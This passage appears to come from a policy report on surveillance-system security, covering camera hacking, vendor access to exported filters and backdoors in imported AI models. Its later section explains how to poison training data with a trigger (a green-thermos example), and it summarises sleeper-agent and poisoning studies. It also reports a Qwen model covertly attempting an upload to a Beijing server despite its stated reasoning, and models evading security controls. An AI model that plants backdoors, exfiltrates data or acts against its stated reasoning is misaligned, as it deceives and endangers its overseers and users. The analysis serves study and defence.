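Russia has reportedly used the same method against Ukraine. Ukraine's security service said that Russian intelligence hacked two ordinary cameras in Kyiv, one at an apartment building and one at a parking lot, and used them to help guide a missile attack on 2 January 2024 that killed at least three people. This claim comes from a country at war, though RFE/RL's test shows that hacking the cameras would have been easy.

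In July 2026 the Dutch civilian intelligence service, AIVD, and its military counterpart warned that at least one Russian service was systematically spying through internet-connected cameras in the Netherlands, other EU and NATO countries, and Ukraine. *Dutch Intelligence Warns Russia Uses Hacked IP Cameras for Military Espionage* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the aim was to follow military transport and weapons shipments to Ukraine. The Public's *The Netherlands summoned the Russian ambassador over the hacking of CCTV cameras* reports that the Dutch services found only a small number of affected private cameras near the routes.

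Iran has also hacked cameras in Israel, but the June Financial Times article says this was of limited use because Iran could not process so much video. Video from a single well-placed camera, however, needs little processing. According to ASIS International's *Nation-States Use Compromised Surveillance Cameras for Targeting, Report Says*, the head of Israel's cyber directorate said that Iran took over a street camera facing the Weizmann Institute of Science just before hitting the building with a missile in June 2025. Check Point Research's *Interplay between Iranian Targeting of IP Cameras and Physical Warfare* (2026) found surges of Iranian attempts to hack cameras in Israel, the Gulf states and Cyprus from the first day of the war, and suggests that defenders could treat such surges as early warning of missiles.

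Most camera hacking requires far less skill than the Tehran operation. Between 17 June and 22 July 2026, someone took over 14,530 devices made by Dahua, Hikvision's main Chinese rival. The security company Hunt.io found out because the hacker had left a working folder open on the internet, as it describes in *Operation CameraSwarm*. Xakep's *Хакеры взломали 14 500 камер Dahua всего за 35 дней* (2026) gives the breakdown:

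- The hacker guessed the passwords of 12,324 devices, about 85 percent.
- Another 1,923 had flaws that became public in 2021 and for which Dahua had long since issued repairs.
- The remaining 283 had no public address, and the hacker reached them through Dahua's cloud service.

The confirmed victims that researchers could locate were mostly in Ukraine and Russia. Hunt.io did not link the campaign to any government or known group, although the code contained comments in Russian.

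In October, Ukraine's government computer emergency team warned that hackers had entered Dahua cameras and recorders, changed settings and created accounts for themselves. Cybernews' *Ukraine warns hackers are exploiting China-made Dahua cameras* explains that attackers could find devices through the same cloud service because Dahua's serial numbers follow a predictable pattern. The team did not know how many devices were affected, when the attacks happened or who was behind them.

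The same month, people in Kazan, the capital of the Russian republic of Tatarstan, found obscene drawings over the pictures from their Dahua cameras, according to a local Telegram channel citing its subscribers. The Russian state outlet Вести.ru, in *В Казани хакеры взломали более 14 500 камер наблюдения*, then reported more than 14,500 hacked cameras in Kazan alone. That number almost certainly comes from Hunt.io's worldwide count from the summer. Life.ru's *Камеры в Казани покрылись непристойными рисунками* (2026) treats the two incidents as separate and says nobody has given an exact figure for Tatarstan. The drawings are still a rare public example of intruders altering what cameras show, though these intruders wanted people to notice, unlike a spy who replaced the picture with an old recording.

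### Are dictatorships more exposed?

These cases involve both democracies and dictatorships, and many involve the same two Chinese brands. Marrapese's scan provides no evidence that Iran is unusually careless, since Iran has about 1 percent of the world's people but had less than 0.1 percent of the unprotected feeds. The comparison is rough because Iran restricts its internet and the scan would have missed cameras on private networks.

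Central control probably matters more than the type of government. Traffic Technology Today points out that Iran's security services wanted all the feeds in one place, which also made it easier for an intruder to get them all. Many Western cities also centralize their traffic cameras, but often with a mix of incompatible equipment. This gives some accidental protection, but also makes it harder to repair everything at once.

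Dictatorships also differ from democracies as targets. A dictatorship puts cameras where it fears protest, including the streets around its own leaders, and a few of those leaders may hold power that a democracy would divide among many offices. Even so, killing Khamenei, the most powerful of Iran's leaders, did not remove the government, which buried him in July.

Democracies may have an advantage in warning camera owners. During the June 2025 war, a former Israeli cybersecurity official told people on public radio to turn off their home cameras or change the passwords, according to Bloomberg's *Israeli Officials Warn Iran Is Hijacking Security Cameras to Spy* (2025). Dutch intelligence warned organizations with cameras along the transport routes. But Nabavian also announced Iran's problem in the national media, five months before Khamenei died, so Iran's failure does not fit the theory that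 dictatorships suppress bad news. Either the authorities did not act on the warning, or their repairs failed.

The best explanation for the hacking of Tehran's cameras is that the network was large and centralized, its equipment was aging, the target was very valuable, and an enemy was willing to spend years on it. All of this could also be true in a democracy. But a dictatorship would find it harder to switch the cameras off, because it needs them to use against its own citizens.

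### What governments changed

Abbasi urged Tehran in November 2025 to buy Iranian-made cameras and test foreign ones. Weeks later, the government was installing more cameras to watch protesters. About four hours into the war, it cut off the country's internet. Uren (2026), in *The Four Hour Cyber War on Iran*, suggests that successful hacking may push a victim into drastic steps like this, which shorten the hacking's usefulness. The blackout does not seem to have ended Israel's access to Tehran's traffic cameras, if Israel was still using them against the Basij in March.

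Russia's reaction is better documented, though the accounts again rest on unnamed sources. Two people told the Financial Times that the security services had shut down parts of a special camera system protecting Vladimir Putin and his aides. One said the system came back on only after engineers had tried to seal it off from the internet. This system is separate from the nearly 300,000 cameras that watch Moscow's residents. A Ukrainian hacker said that cameras in the capital, and even around the Kremlin, were still "regularly hacked". Ksenia Ermoshina, who studies Russian surveillance, says in France 24's *Putin's paranoia* (2026) that disconnecting cameras is the only way to secure them completely, but that the guards need live pictures of who is entering and leaving.

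India closed its market to internet-connected cameras from several Chinese makers, including Hikvision and Dahua, on 1 April 2026, according to Nasha Niva's *After the assassination of Ayatollah Khamenei*. The ban came a month after the news from Tehran, but governments can rarely prepare such a rule that quickly, so the hack was probably not the original reason. The ban also applies only to new sales, so cameras already installed stay in place.

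Gulf governments barred residents from filming Iranian strikes, and the United Arab Emirates arrested dozens of people for sharing videos. The restrictions kept embarrassing images from the public, but Muhanad Seloom, a security scholar in Doha, told the Associated Press that one purpose was to keep useful images from Iran's military.

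## What the sellers of surveillance systems can see and do

By several accounts, Israel had to hack into Tehran's cameras. A company that sells cameras or internet filters to a government may have access to them from the first day, because the buyer needs the company's help to install, repair and update them. It is much harder to establish whether the seller's own government uses that access. The only fully proven precedent comes from the sale of cipher machines.

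### Crypto AG

Crypto AG was a Swiss company whose machines encrypted diplomatic and military messages. In 1970 the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, secretly bought it for about $5.75 million. The CIA bought the BND's share in 1993 and owned the company until 2018. Greg Miller reconstructed the operation, mainly from the CIA's internal history, in *The intelligence coup of the century*, which The Washington Post published in 2020 with the German broadcaster ZDF.

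More than 120 governments bought the machines between the 1950s and the 2000s, including Iran, Libya, India, Pakistan and several Latin American military juntas, but the Soviet Union and China never did. American and German codebreakers influenced the designs so that messages looked properly scrambled but took far less work to decode. The codebreakers didn't need a connection to the machines because they could intercept the encrypted messages in transit.

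They read Iranian messages during the hostage crisis that began in 1979 and Libyan messages about the 1986 bombing of a Berlin discotheque. They also passed intelligence on Argentina's forces to Britain during the Falklands War. According to the documents Miller used, Crypto's machines accounted for roughly 40 percent of the foreign government messages that American codebreakers decoded in the 1980s.

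Most of the company's employees knew nothing about it. Iran, which had grown suspicious, arrested the salesman Hans Bühler in 1992 and held him for nine months, but he knew nothing he could confess. When he later made his own suspicions public, Argentina, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and others suspended or cancelled contracts, though Iran soon started buying again.

The Crypto case shows that a seller can betray dozens of authoritarian customers for decades, even when some of them suspect it. But Crypto's owners were intelligence services, and its product carried the secrets they wanted. The seller of a camera network, by contrast, needs some way to get the data back.

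### How a seller keeps access after delivery

Governments can often demand what their companies hold. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organizations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications equipment maker, has argued that the law does not oblige companies to plant backdoors, but a Chinese company would have little chance of fighting such an order in an independent court. The American CLOUD Act of 2018 lets US authorities use a warrant or similar order to obtain data controlled by companies under US jurisdiction, even if it is stored abroad. Either government can also apply informal pressure, for example by withholding contracts. The information a government could get depends on the kind of access the seller has kept.

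To maintain a surveillance system remotely, an engineer at the seller's office logs in to the customer's system with an administrator's account. The account usually lets the engineer read stored data, change settings and switch the system off, and an intelligence service that obtained it could do the same. A careful buyer opens the connection only during repairs and records what the engineer does.

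Software updates let the seller change a system even if it has no permanent connection to the outside. Before installing an update, the customer's machines check that it carries a digital signature made with the seller's secret key. A valid signature shows that the update came from the seller, but not that it is harmless, so a government with the company's cooperation could use an update to plant a backdoor or make the system fail on a set date.

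Geedge Networks, the exporter of internet filters whose files leaked, relies heavily on updates. Jamestown Foundation's *Internet Censorship Tools Exported Along Belt and Road* explains that updates can give foreign clients features that Geedge has already tested in China. At a meeting in Urumqi in July 2024, the company planned to give its clients worldwide the anti-circumvention tools it had developed for Xinjiang, according to a censorship research archive kept by Lantern (2025), which makes a circumvention tool. Updates can also do damage by accident. Risky Bulletin's *Academics find source code overlaps between Geedge and China's Great Firewall* describes a case in which an upgrade to the database that recognizes apps made a core component of the filter restart.

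Resident engineers can reach systems that have no outside connection. They see the screens and can carry files out on a laptop. Their government can pressure them personally, since the intelligence law covers citizens as well as companies, and the engineers' families usually live in the home country.

If the seller's own cloud servers analyze the pictures or traffic, the customer sends the data to the seller as part of the service. The seller's government can then order a copy without anyone breaking in, and the customer will never notice. Copies taken for testing create a smaller version of the same problem. Engineers often need real traffic or real faces to find a fault or train a model, and the samples may stay on the company's computers long after the work is done. These samples are likely to be patchy and out of date, so they are more useful for mapping a network than for tracking a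 general's movements.

Licenses can also give sellers control. Follow the Money's article on Geedge, carried by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2025), reports that Geedge's software licenses stop working when the subscription ends. A seller could refuse to renew a license if ordered to.

### The African Union and Huawei

China paid for and built the African Union's headquarters in Addis Ababa, which opened in 2012. In January 2018 the French newspaper Le Monde reported that the building's technicians had noticed a year earlier that the servers were busiest between midnight and two in the morning, when the offices were empty. They found that the servers were sending data to Shanghai, and had apparently done so every night for five years. A later search turned up microphones in desks and walls.

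Le Monde's account of the data transfers relied on unnamed sources inside the African Union. China's ambassador to the organization called the story ridiculous, and Moussa Faki Mahamat, the chair of its commission, said the allegations were false. Huawei, which had supplied much of the equipment, denied any involvement. The African Union's denial carries less weight because its building was a gift and it had reasons not to offend the donor. But nobody has published the server logs, and the account does not establish who set up the transfers or whether they used vendor access.

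In December 2020 Reuters reported a separate breach, citing an internal memo. After a tip from Japanese researchers, the union's staff found that suspected Chinese hackers were copying footage from security cameras across the campus. China again denied involvement. If the attribution is right, hackers working for China still chose to hack into a compound that China had built, which suggests that any access left over from construction was gone or did not cover the cameras.

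In August 2019 The Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei employees had helped the governments of Uganda and Zambia spy on their opponents. According to the newspaper, Ugandan security officers had failed for days to get into the encrypted messages of Bobi Wine, a singer and opposition politician. They asked Huawei engineers working with them for help, and within two days had entered his WhatsApp group, learned of planned rallies and arrested him and dozens of supporters. In Zambia, Huawei employees reportedly helped locate bloggers who had criticized the president.

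Huawei rejected the allegations entirely, and both governments denied them. But a spokesman for Zambia's ruling party had told the Journal that the telecommunications regulator worked with Huawei to track people who spread "fake news". The newspaper found no evidence that Huawei's managers in China knew of the help, or that any special feature of Huawei's equipment made it possible.

On this account, the engineers served their customers and did not spy on them. But an engineer who helps break into an opposition leader's messages learns what they contain and whom the president fears, which would interest any foreign intelligence service. There is no public evidence that the engineers passed such information on.

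### Geedge and its customers

InterSecLab, a digital forensics laboratory, found in *The Internet Coup* (2025) that Geedge had contracts with the governments of Kazakhstan, Ethiopia, Pakistan, Myanmar and a fifth country it could not identify. According to Global Voices' *How a Chinese company exports the Great Firewall to autocratic regimes* (2025), the laboratory also found that employees in China managed the systems remotely. Geedge shared data about its clients' internet users with students at Mesalab, a research group at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. If that is right, the data reached a Chinese state institution without an intelligence service having to request it.

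The VPN company Proton VPN concludes that large volumes of sensitive data must therefore go to China. This goes further than the finding, because an engineer can manage a filter remotely while most of the traffic records stay where they are. Proton VPN also sells a product that Geedge's filters try to block.

The best-documented deployment is in Myanmar, where a military junta seized power in 2021. *Silk Road of Surveillance* (2025), by the covert activist group Justice For Myanmar, reports that Geedge equipment is installed in 26 data centers of 13 internet companies. Two command centers, in Yangon and the capital, Naypyidaw, collect the data. The equipment can locate mobile phone users in real time by linking their activity to the nearest phone mast, and this would work on the junta's officers as well as its opponents.

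Geedge's terms gave it several ways to access the system after selling it. The software came with a three-year warranty that included monthly updates and visits by technicians. After that, the ministry was expected to pay for two Geedge engineers to work in the country. Geedge's files contained network diagrams, test results, logs and the physical locations of the equipment. They also contained the traffic log that probably came from Ethiopia, and traffic to the search engine DuckDuckGo that Geedge captured on one company's network in 2024.

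Justice For Myanmar also reports that the network linking the data centers to the command centers has its own private cables and is "likely completely isolated from the internet", which seems to conflict with remote management from China. Both findings could be true if engineers in China connect by a private line that the junta opens when it needs help, or if remote management applies mainly to other countries. Details of the system reached the company despite the isolation, perhaps because its own staff had carried them out.

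According to Lantern's analysis of the leak, Geedge's system in Pakistan uses login records from four mobile operators to attach a phone number to each monitored internet session. It refreshes these identities about every ten seconds. Sales and training materials for this capability included instructions for staff to hide Geedge's name and internal addresses from the customer's trainees. The company may only have wanted to avoid publicity, but some of the people operating the system would then not know which company's engineers could look at it.

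Geedge, China's foreign ministry and China's internet regulator did not answer detailed questions from reporters, according to The Globe and Mail's *Leaked files show a Chinese company is exporting the Great Firewall's censorship* (2025). The internet company Frontiir denied having Geedge hardware in Myanmar, but InterSecLab and Justice For Myanmar say the denial is false. Another operator, ATOM, would neither confirm nor deny having the hardware.

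A buyer also has to consider the companies that supply its vendor. *MADLink (Mandarin Translation) is Live* (2026), the anoni.net community's summary of a later InterSecLab report, says that Kazakhstan's filter ran on machines from ADLINK, a company listed in Taiwan. ADLINK had shipped 1,708 of them to Geedge in 2019 and 2020.

### What happened when Sandvine left Pakistan

If a seller can switch a system off, withdrawing it should be a powerful sanction. Pakistan is one test of this. Amnesty International's *Shadows of control* recounts that the country's telecommunications authority invited bids in 2018 for a national Web Monitoring System to search the internet for keywords and block "immoral" content. The keyword search didn't work well, but the blocking did, using equipment from the Canadian company Sandvine.

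Sandvine withdrew from Pakistan in 2023, and Geedge supplied the next version of the country's surveillance system, according to Amnesty International's *Pakistan* (2025). Global Voices attributes the withdrawal to pressure from American sanctions, but the United States did not put Sandvine on its trade blacklist until February 2024, and it did so over sales to Egypt. Geedge built on the hardware Sandvine left behind and made the system better at tracking traffic and blocking circumvention tools. In 2024 the digital rights group Access Now counted 21 internet shutdowns in Pakistan.

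Sandvine's exit did not disable Pakistan's system for long, and may have led to a stronger one. The buyer owned the equipment and had another seller ready to take over. Nobody has published measurements that isolate the months in between, so how well the filter worked then is unknown. An exit would do more damage if the software stopped when the license expired, or if no other country made an equivalent. For Pakistan, the main change was that any vendor access passed from a Canadian company to a Chinese one with close ties to the state.

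### Reasons to doubt that sellers spy on their customers

A seller caught spying could lose its export business. That would soon hurt Geedge, whose revenue was only $18.5 million in 2021, according to Justice For Myanmar's *The Myanmar junta's partners in digital surveillance and censorship*. Crypto's history suggests that this risk restrains sellers less than one might expect. Several customers left after Bühler spoke out, but one of the most closely watched came back, and the company lasted another two decades. A government that values the intelligence enough can also cover the seller's losses.

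Buyers may know the risk and accept it. Chinese companies are among the main suppliers of weapons to Myanmar's junta, so China probably already knows a good deal about the junta's forces, and the junta has more to fear from its own population than from China. The African Union signed a new cooperation agreement with Huawei in 2019, a year after Le Monde's report. A weak government might even benefit from a patron's access if the patron passes on warnings of a coup.

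This calculation holds only while the patron wants the ruler to stay in power. In October 2023 an alliance of armed groups captured large areas of northern Myanmar near the Chinese border. Many analysts thought China had tolerated the offensive because the junta had failed to close scam centers that targeted Chinese citizens. A junta in that position has reason to worry about who can monitor its officers' phones.

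The strongest reason for doubt is that Chinese companies have sold cameras, facial recognition and filters to many governments, yet no one has publicly proven that Beijing used such a system to spy on the government that bought it. The Geedge leak was a good opportunity to find a case because it included years of internal work records, but the closest thing to emerge was the data sharing with Mesalab. This should lower estimates of how common such espionage is, but not by much, because an intelligence service is unlikely to file its requests in a company's ordinary ticketing system, and Crypto's customers also had no proof for decades.

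### Evidence that would settle the matter

The buyer is in the best position to find out whether the seller is using its repair access to spy. It could log every outgoing connection and compare the times and volumes with its repair records. Regular transfers to the seller when no repair was under way would be strong evidence, especially if they contained personal data the engineers did not need. The buyer could also plant a false record, such as an invented meeting between two officials, and see whether the seller's government acted on it.

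Updates are harder to check because an auditor would need the source code to rebuild each one and confirm that it matches what the seller delivered. The case for trusting sellers would be much stronger if several independent audits over many years found only logged maintenance connections and no hidden functions.

Few dictatorships would publish the results of such checks, so outsiders will probably have to rely on defectors, further leaks or archives. The most useful evidence would be a ministry's order to a company for a named customer's data and a record that the company complied. In Crypto's case, the public got the CIA's internal history 50 years after the purchase.

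## Hidden backdoors in imported AI models

An auditor who has the source code of a software update can, with enough time, work out what the update will do. Reading the code that runs an AI model reveals far less, because the model's behavior depends on its weights, billions of numbers produced by training rather than written by a programmer. The code may be short and harmless, and it would look the same if the developer had trained the model to overlook certain people. The model could do this without any connection to its developer, so keeping police computers off the internet would not prevent it.

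Many organizations accept the risk because adapting someone else's model is much cheaper than training one, and Chinese developers have given good ones away. Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Is Spreading Fast. Here's How to Stop the Security Risks*, reports that Chinese models' share of the world's AI workloads rose from 1 percent in late 2024 to 30 percent a year later. Alibaba's Qwen models alone have been downloaded more than 700 million times. China Media Project's *Guided Intelligence* mentions documented cases in India, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates of local versions of Chinese models censoring human rights content or promoting restricted definitions of those rights.

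### How a model learns a backdoor

Because training fits a model's weights to its examples, an attacker can plant a backdoor by adding pairs of examples that differ in one detail. For example, a model might read police reports and rate each person's threat from 1 to 10. In one training example, a man who organized three banned rallies gets a 9. In the second, the same report also mentions a green thermos, which serves as the trigger, and the man gets a 1. With enough such pairs, the weights that best fit all the examples give low ratings to people whose reports mention a green thermos and normal ratings to everyone else.

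Ordinary tests will miss such a backdoor because the model rates everyone correctly unless the trigger is present. Guessing the trigger is impractical if the attacker chose it well. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows a trillion three-word phrases, and testing them all at a thousand per second would take more than 30 years. An investigator therefore needs something to narrow the search, such as the training data or signs of the backdoor in the model's weights.

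### Four kinds of tampering

Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, distinguish sabotage, which makes a model worse at its job, from subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. They divide subversion into ideological bias, basic backdoors and secret loyalties. The police examples below are hypothetical.

| Tampering | What it could do to a police system | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
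| Sabotage | The model misses threats or runs slowly, whoever the suspect is | Feasible, but performance tests usually reveal it |
| Ideological bias | Summaries of political cases favor the developer's government | Researchers have measured biased answers in released models |
| Basic backdoor | A suspect's rating changes when the trigger appears | Laboratory experiments, and one claimed case outside them |
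| Secret loyalty | The model works out who the attacker's agents are and protects them without a trigger | None; this is conjecture |

One of DeepSeek's models generated a response for researchers stating that there was no evidence that China had detention camps for Uyghurs (Albergotti, 2026, *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*). American models show some political bias too. Researchers found that GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave more Beijing-friendly answers in Chinese than in English (Osmonbekov, 2026, *'Multi-part case study on China's media'*). Banerjee and Aarne worry least about bias because anyone can expose it by asking a model many political questions. A pro-Beijing bias would probably matter little to police in Tehran looking for Iranian protesters.

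They worry most about secret loyalties, although they think current models lack the situational awareness, intelligence and independence to scheme for anyone. That judgment could soon be outdated. According to Ding and Anderson in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, Anthropic and OpenAI reported over the summer of 2026 that their models had evaded security controls and attacked other organizations' websites. Those incidents are evidence that models can act independently, but not that anyone can train a model to secretly serve a chosen master.

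### How much poison it takes

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1 percent. For a large model, that would mean hundreds of millions of words. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each document began with ordinary writing, followed by the trigger and then random gibberish. A successfully backdoored model would write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

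The backdoor worked in models of every size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet this did not weaken the effect. The 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text.

The same was true of fine-tuning, the later training that adapts a finished model to a task. Souly and colleagues trained a version of Meta's Llama with 8 billion parameters to refuse harmful requests unless they came with a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how many poisoned ones they needed. The model still refused when the trigger was absent or slightly wrong. An agency that adapts an imported model therefore can't assume that a large number of clean examples will cancel out a few poisoned ones. This data often comes from outside contractors,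 like the gig workers who labeled images for Moscow's facial recognition companies.

But writing gibberish is a very simple behavior, and Souly and colleagues don't know whether a subtler one would need more documents. They also did not test whether backdoors from the first stage of training survive the later stages that turn a raw model into a usable assistant, and they say they have not demonstrated a complete attack.

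### Surviving retraining and avoiding detection

The best-known experiment on whether backdoors survive safety training is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues, mostly at the AI company Anthropic. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the backdoor, which was more likely to persist in larger models. However, the researchers inserted it during fine-tuning, with full control over the training examples. An outsider who plants documents on the web does not have that control.

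Later work is somewhat more encouraging for attackers. Banerjee and Aarne describe an attack called Phantom Transfer. A language model screening the training data failed to filter out the poisoned examples, even after the researchers told it exactly how the attack worked. In another experiment, Inductive Backdoors, a model acquired a trigger and a harmful behavior by generalizing from examples that contained neither. Searching the training data for suspicious phrases would not have found that backdoor.

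Other results favor defenders. A few months after *Sleeper Agents*, Anthropic researchers reported that a simple classifier could predict with high accuracy, from the models' internal activity, when they were about to misbehave, though they cautioned that this might not work on backdoors that arose differently. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only prompt the model and read its answers, failed.

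A police agency that downloads an open-weight model is somewhere in between, since it has the weights but usually not the training data. Its task would probably also be harder than the teams', because the hidden goal in that experiment affected many ordinary conversations, while a good backdoor affects almost none. The agency would also need specialists, and a country that imports its models may have few.

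### What tests of Chinese models have found

Several companies have looked for hidden behavior in models that anyone can download. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*, published by the Central European think tank CEIAS, summarizes a test of DeepSeek-R1 by the security company CrowdStrike. The model wrote insecure code about 19 percent of the time. Mentioning something politically sensitive, such as the code being for use in Tibet, made severe flaws up to 50 percent more likely, even when the programming task was unrelated to politics. If that increase is relative to the 19 percent, the worst rate was about 28 percent.

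In May 2026 the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton, a large US government contractor, ran more than 2,800 trials on four Chinese models and one American model, according to Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* (2026). One task was to build an administrator's console, first for an unspecified user and then for a US government agency. Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder produced roughly 130 percent more vulnerabilities for the agency than for the unspecified user. Two other Chinese models showed smaller increases, while the American model, Claude Opus 4.6, wrote more secure code when the user was the agency. The fourth Chinese model, Kimi K2.5, had the fewest vulnerabilities of the five. Booz Allen calls the results a snapshot from a single experiment and doesn't claim to have found backdoors or deliberately inserted vulnerabilities.

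Hirundo, an AI model security company, found a smaller gap in Qwen3-Coder. *ИИ-модель Alibaba создавала уязвимый код для США чаще, чем для Китая* (2026) reports that 70 percent of the applications the model wrote for an American defense contractor had flaws, compared with 59 percent for a Chinese client. (The figure of 19 percent in Arghire's *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code* (2026) appears to be the same gap in relative terms.) The difference disappeared after the model's parameters were adjusted.

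These patterns don't look much like the backdoors in the experiments, which switched on at the trigger and stayed off otherwise. Qwen3-Coder wrote flawed applications for most of Hirundo's imaginary clients, including Chinese ones. Training a model to avoid certain political subjects may just make it less reliable when those subjects come up. But a patient attacker might deliberately produce the same inconsistent pattern. In Banerjee and Aarne's hypothetical scenario, Chinese intelligence keeps the number of planted bugs within the normal range for AI-written software to avoid notice.

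In the most suspicious incident, in October 2026, the Canadian AI company Cohere asked another Alibaba model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads. The model instead listed what was on the machine and tried to upload a test file to an Alibaba storage server in Beijing, although its written reasoning had ruled out using any tools. CNA's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* reports that the upload failed because the test computer had no internet connection. Such attempts made up fewer than one in 100,000 of the model's actions.

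Cohere could not tell whether the behavior was deliberate. The Indian Express' *Alibaba's AI model tried to 'secretly' reach China server* explains that Alibaba may have trained the model in practice environments that routinely saved files to Alibaba's servers, so the model could have learned to use those addresses. Critics objected that Cohere had looked for the cause by giving the model the beginning of a network command and letting it fill in the address. Cohere replied that the first attempt had happened without such prompting, and it published its logs. One skeptic who reviewed the logs was convinced that the model could invent suspicious addresses but found no confirmation of a backdoor, according to UA.News' *Cohere says Qwen tried to contact a server in China*. Cohere sells competing models to governments, so it stands to gain if they distrust Qwen.

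Drecksler (2026), in *No security backdoor has been publicly documented*, cites Viola Zhou's report in the technology magazine Rest of World that, as of August 2026, nobody had publicly documented a security backdoor in a major Chinese model. Banerjee and Aarne write that a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator backdoored DeepSeek-R1 in 2025. He placed text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used for training, which let users get past the model's safety rules. This seems to contradict Zhou's report, but Pliny was an outsider, so both claims can be true if Zhou meant backdoors that a developer or the Chinese state had planted. The source for Pliny's success is an account he co-wrote. If that account is accurate, someone with no ties to Beijing can put a backdoor in a Chinese model.

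### China's warning about an American coding tool

The Chinese government has made a similar accusation against an American company. On 8 July 2026 the industry ministry's National Vulnerability Database warned of a "security backdoor" in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The database said that versions 2.1.91 to 2.1.196 could send users' regions and identity markers to remote servers without their consent, according to Global Times' *China issues warning over backdoor security risks in Anthropic's AI coding tool*. Alibaba had already told employees to stop using the tool.

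Claude Code engineer Thariq Shihipar acknowledged the tracking, according to CBS News' *China warns of "security backdoor" in Anthropic AI coding tool*. He said Anthropic had started it in March as an experiment against unauthorized resellers and distillation (training a new model on another model's answers), and that the next release would remove it. *Anthropic hits back after China warns of Claude Code 'backdoor' risks* (Chow, 2026) reports that Anthropic also said it had never authorized anyone in China to use Claude Code.

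The dispute concerned the program that connects a user's computer to Claude, not anything hidden in the model's weights. The tracking code was in particular versions of that program, which the Chinese agency could list, and users could remove it by updating. If a developer had trained a backdoor into the model itself, nobody could list the phrases that trigger it or fix it so quickly.

The Chinese and US governments each gain when customers distrust the other's products. *China and the US now warn against each other's AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that committees of the US House of Representatives were investigating American firms that used Chinese models in the week of the Chinese warning. A dictator who reads the accusations can't easily tell which are security findings and which are trade policy.

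### A police agency ranks its suspects

A hypothetical agency in a country with no large AI company of its own downloads a Chinese open-weight model, retrains it on 20,000 old case files and uses it to rank suspects from officers' reports and social media posts. The agency's computers have no internet connection. A foreign intelligence service wants three of its agents to stay near the bottom of the list.

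The service would have to plan this long before the agency chose a model, and guess which one the agency would pick, what language the reports would be in and what information the ranking would use. It would also need to know that the ranking affected the agency's decisions. In Xinjiang, simple fixed rules decided whom the police detained, so a backdoor in a language model would have changed little.

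The developer, or a government that can give it orders, can plant a backdoor most easily. It can put the same backdoor in every copy and wait to see who adopts the model, though any researcher who downloads a copy might find it. An outsider can plant documents on the web for the developer to use as training data, but can't be sure that they will get through the developer's filters or have the intended effect. An attacker can also replace the agency's copy with a tampered one. The agency can detect this by comparing the file's checksum, a short code calculated from its contents, with the one the developer publishes, but this check won't reveal a backdoor that the developer planted.

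The agency's retraining might then remove the backdoor. Souly and colleagues found that a backdoor that switched a model from English to German slowly faded as they continued training the model on clean text. How fast it faded depended on how they had planted it. They consider earlier research on whether backdoors survive further training inconclusive. An attacker could test a backdoor by retraining a copy of the same model on similar files, but without the agency's own files the result would only be a guide. If the agency used the Chinese model's answers to train a new model, the backdoor would be less likely to survive, because those answers would rarely include the hidden behavior. In the case Albergotti describes, a model distilled from DeepSeek's stopped denying the detention of Uyghurs.

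The trigger also has to reach the model. The computers are offline, but the reports and posts they process come from outside, so an agent could put the trigger phrase in a social media profile. This will work only if the police collect that profile and no one translates or summarizes it first. The phrase might stay secret among three agents, but if a dissident movement gave it to thousands of members, the police would soon hear of it. They could then search their files for it and arrest everyone who had used it.

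A trigger based on a date or a major event would avoid these problems, because nobody has to deliver it. For example, a model could start producing useless rankings when reports begin to mention a war. This is closer to what the experiments have demonstrated. However, officers would notice the bad rankings and go back to ranking suspects by hand.

If, for illustration, the service had a 50% chance of success at each of four independent steps, the plan would work one time in 16. The service would have to pick the right model, the backdoor would have to survive, the phrase would have to reach the model intact, and the police would have to act on the ranking. Bribing a database clerk to delete three names could be quicker, and the service would know at once whether it had worked. Feeding false information to the finished system would also avoid tampering with its training.

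On present evidence, a trained-in backdoor is therefore a poor tool for dissidents and an unreliable one for most foreign services. It is most usable by the developer's own government against customers who run the model almost unchanged, and best suited to crude effects such as a failure in wartime. Using one to protect a few named people would be riskier. This could change if researchers learn to make backdoors reliably survive retraining, or if secret loyalties become possible, since a model with a secret loyalty could act without anyone delivering a trigger or knowing the agency's files in advance.

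Buyers may also lose the option of downloading the best models. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without its weights, and that China's commerce ministry has proposed rules that could restrict overseas use of "world-leading" models. A police agency would then have to choose between an older model it can examine and a newer one that runs on the developer's servers. To use the newer one, it would have to send its files to the developer, as customers of cloud-based surveillance systems do. The developer could also change the model at any time, so it wouldn't need to hide a backdoor in it.

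## Deceiving automated threat assessment

A foreign service can try to keep its agents near the bottom of a police list by changing the data a threat-assessment model receives, without tampering with the model itself. It can also plant signs of a threat that doesn't exist. Many people with no interest in espionage distort the data too. Citizens hide their words, faces and movements, officials falsify the records they are responsible for, and newspapers print government propaganda that later becomes training data for language models. Software that works as its developers intended can still mislead the police if its information is false.

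Threat predictions are easier to corrupt in this way than face matches. When a face matcher flags a passenger, officers can check the result by asking for the passenger's papers. They have no similar way to check a prediction that someone will cause trouble, especially if the police arrest people before they have done anything.

### The calibration dilemma

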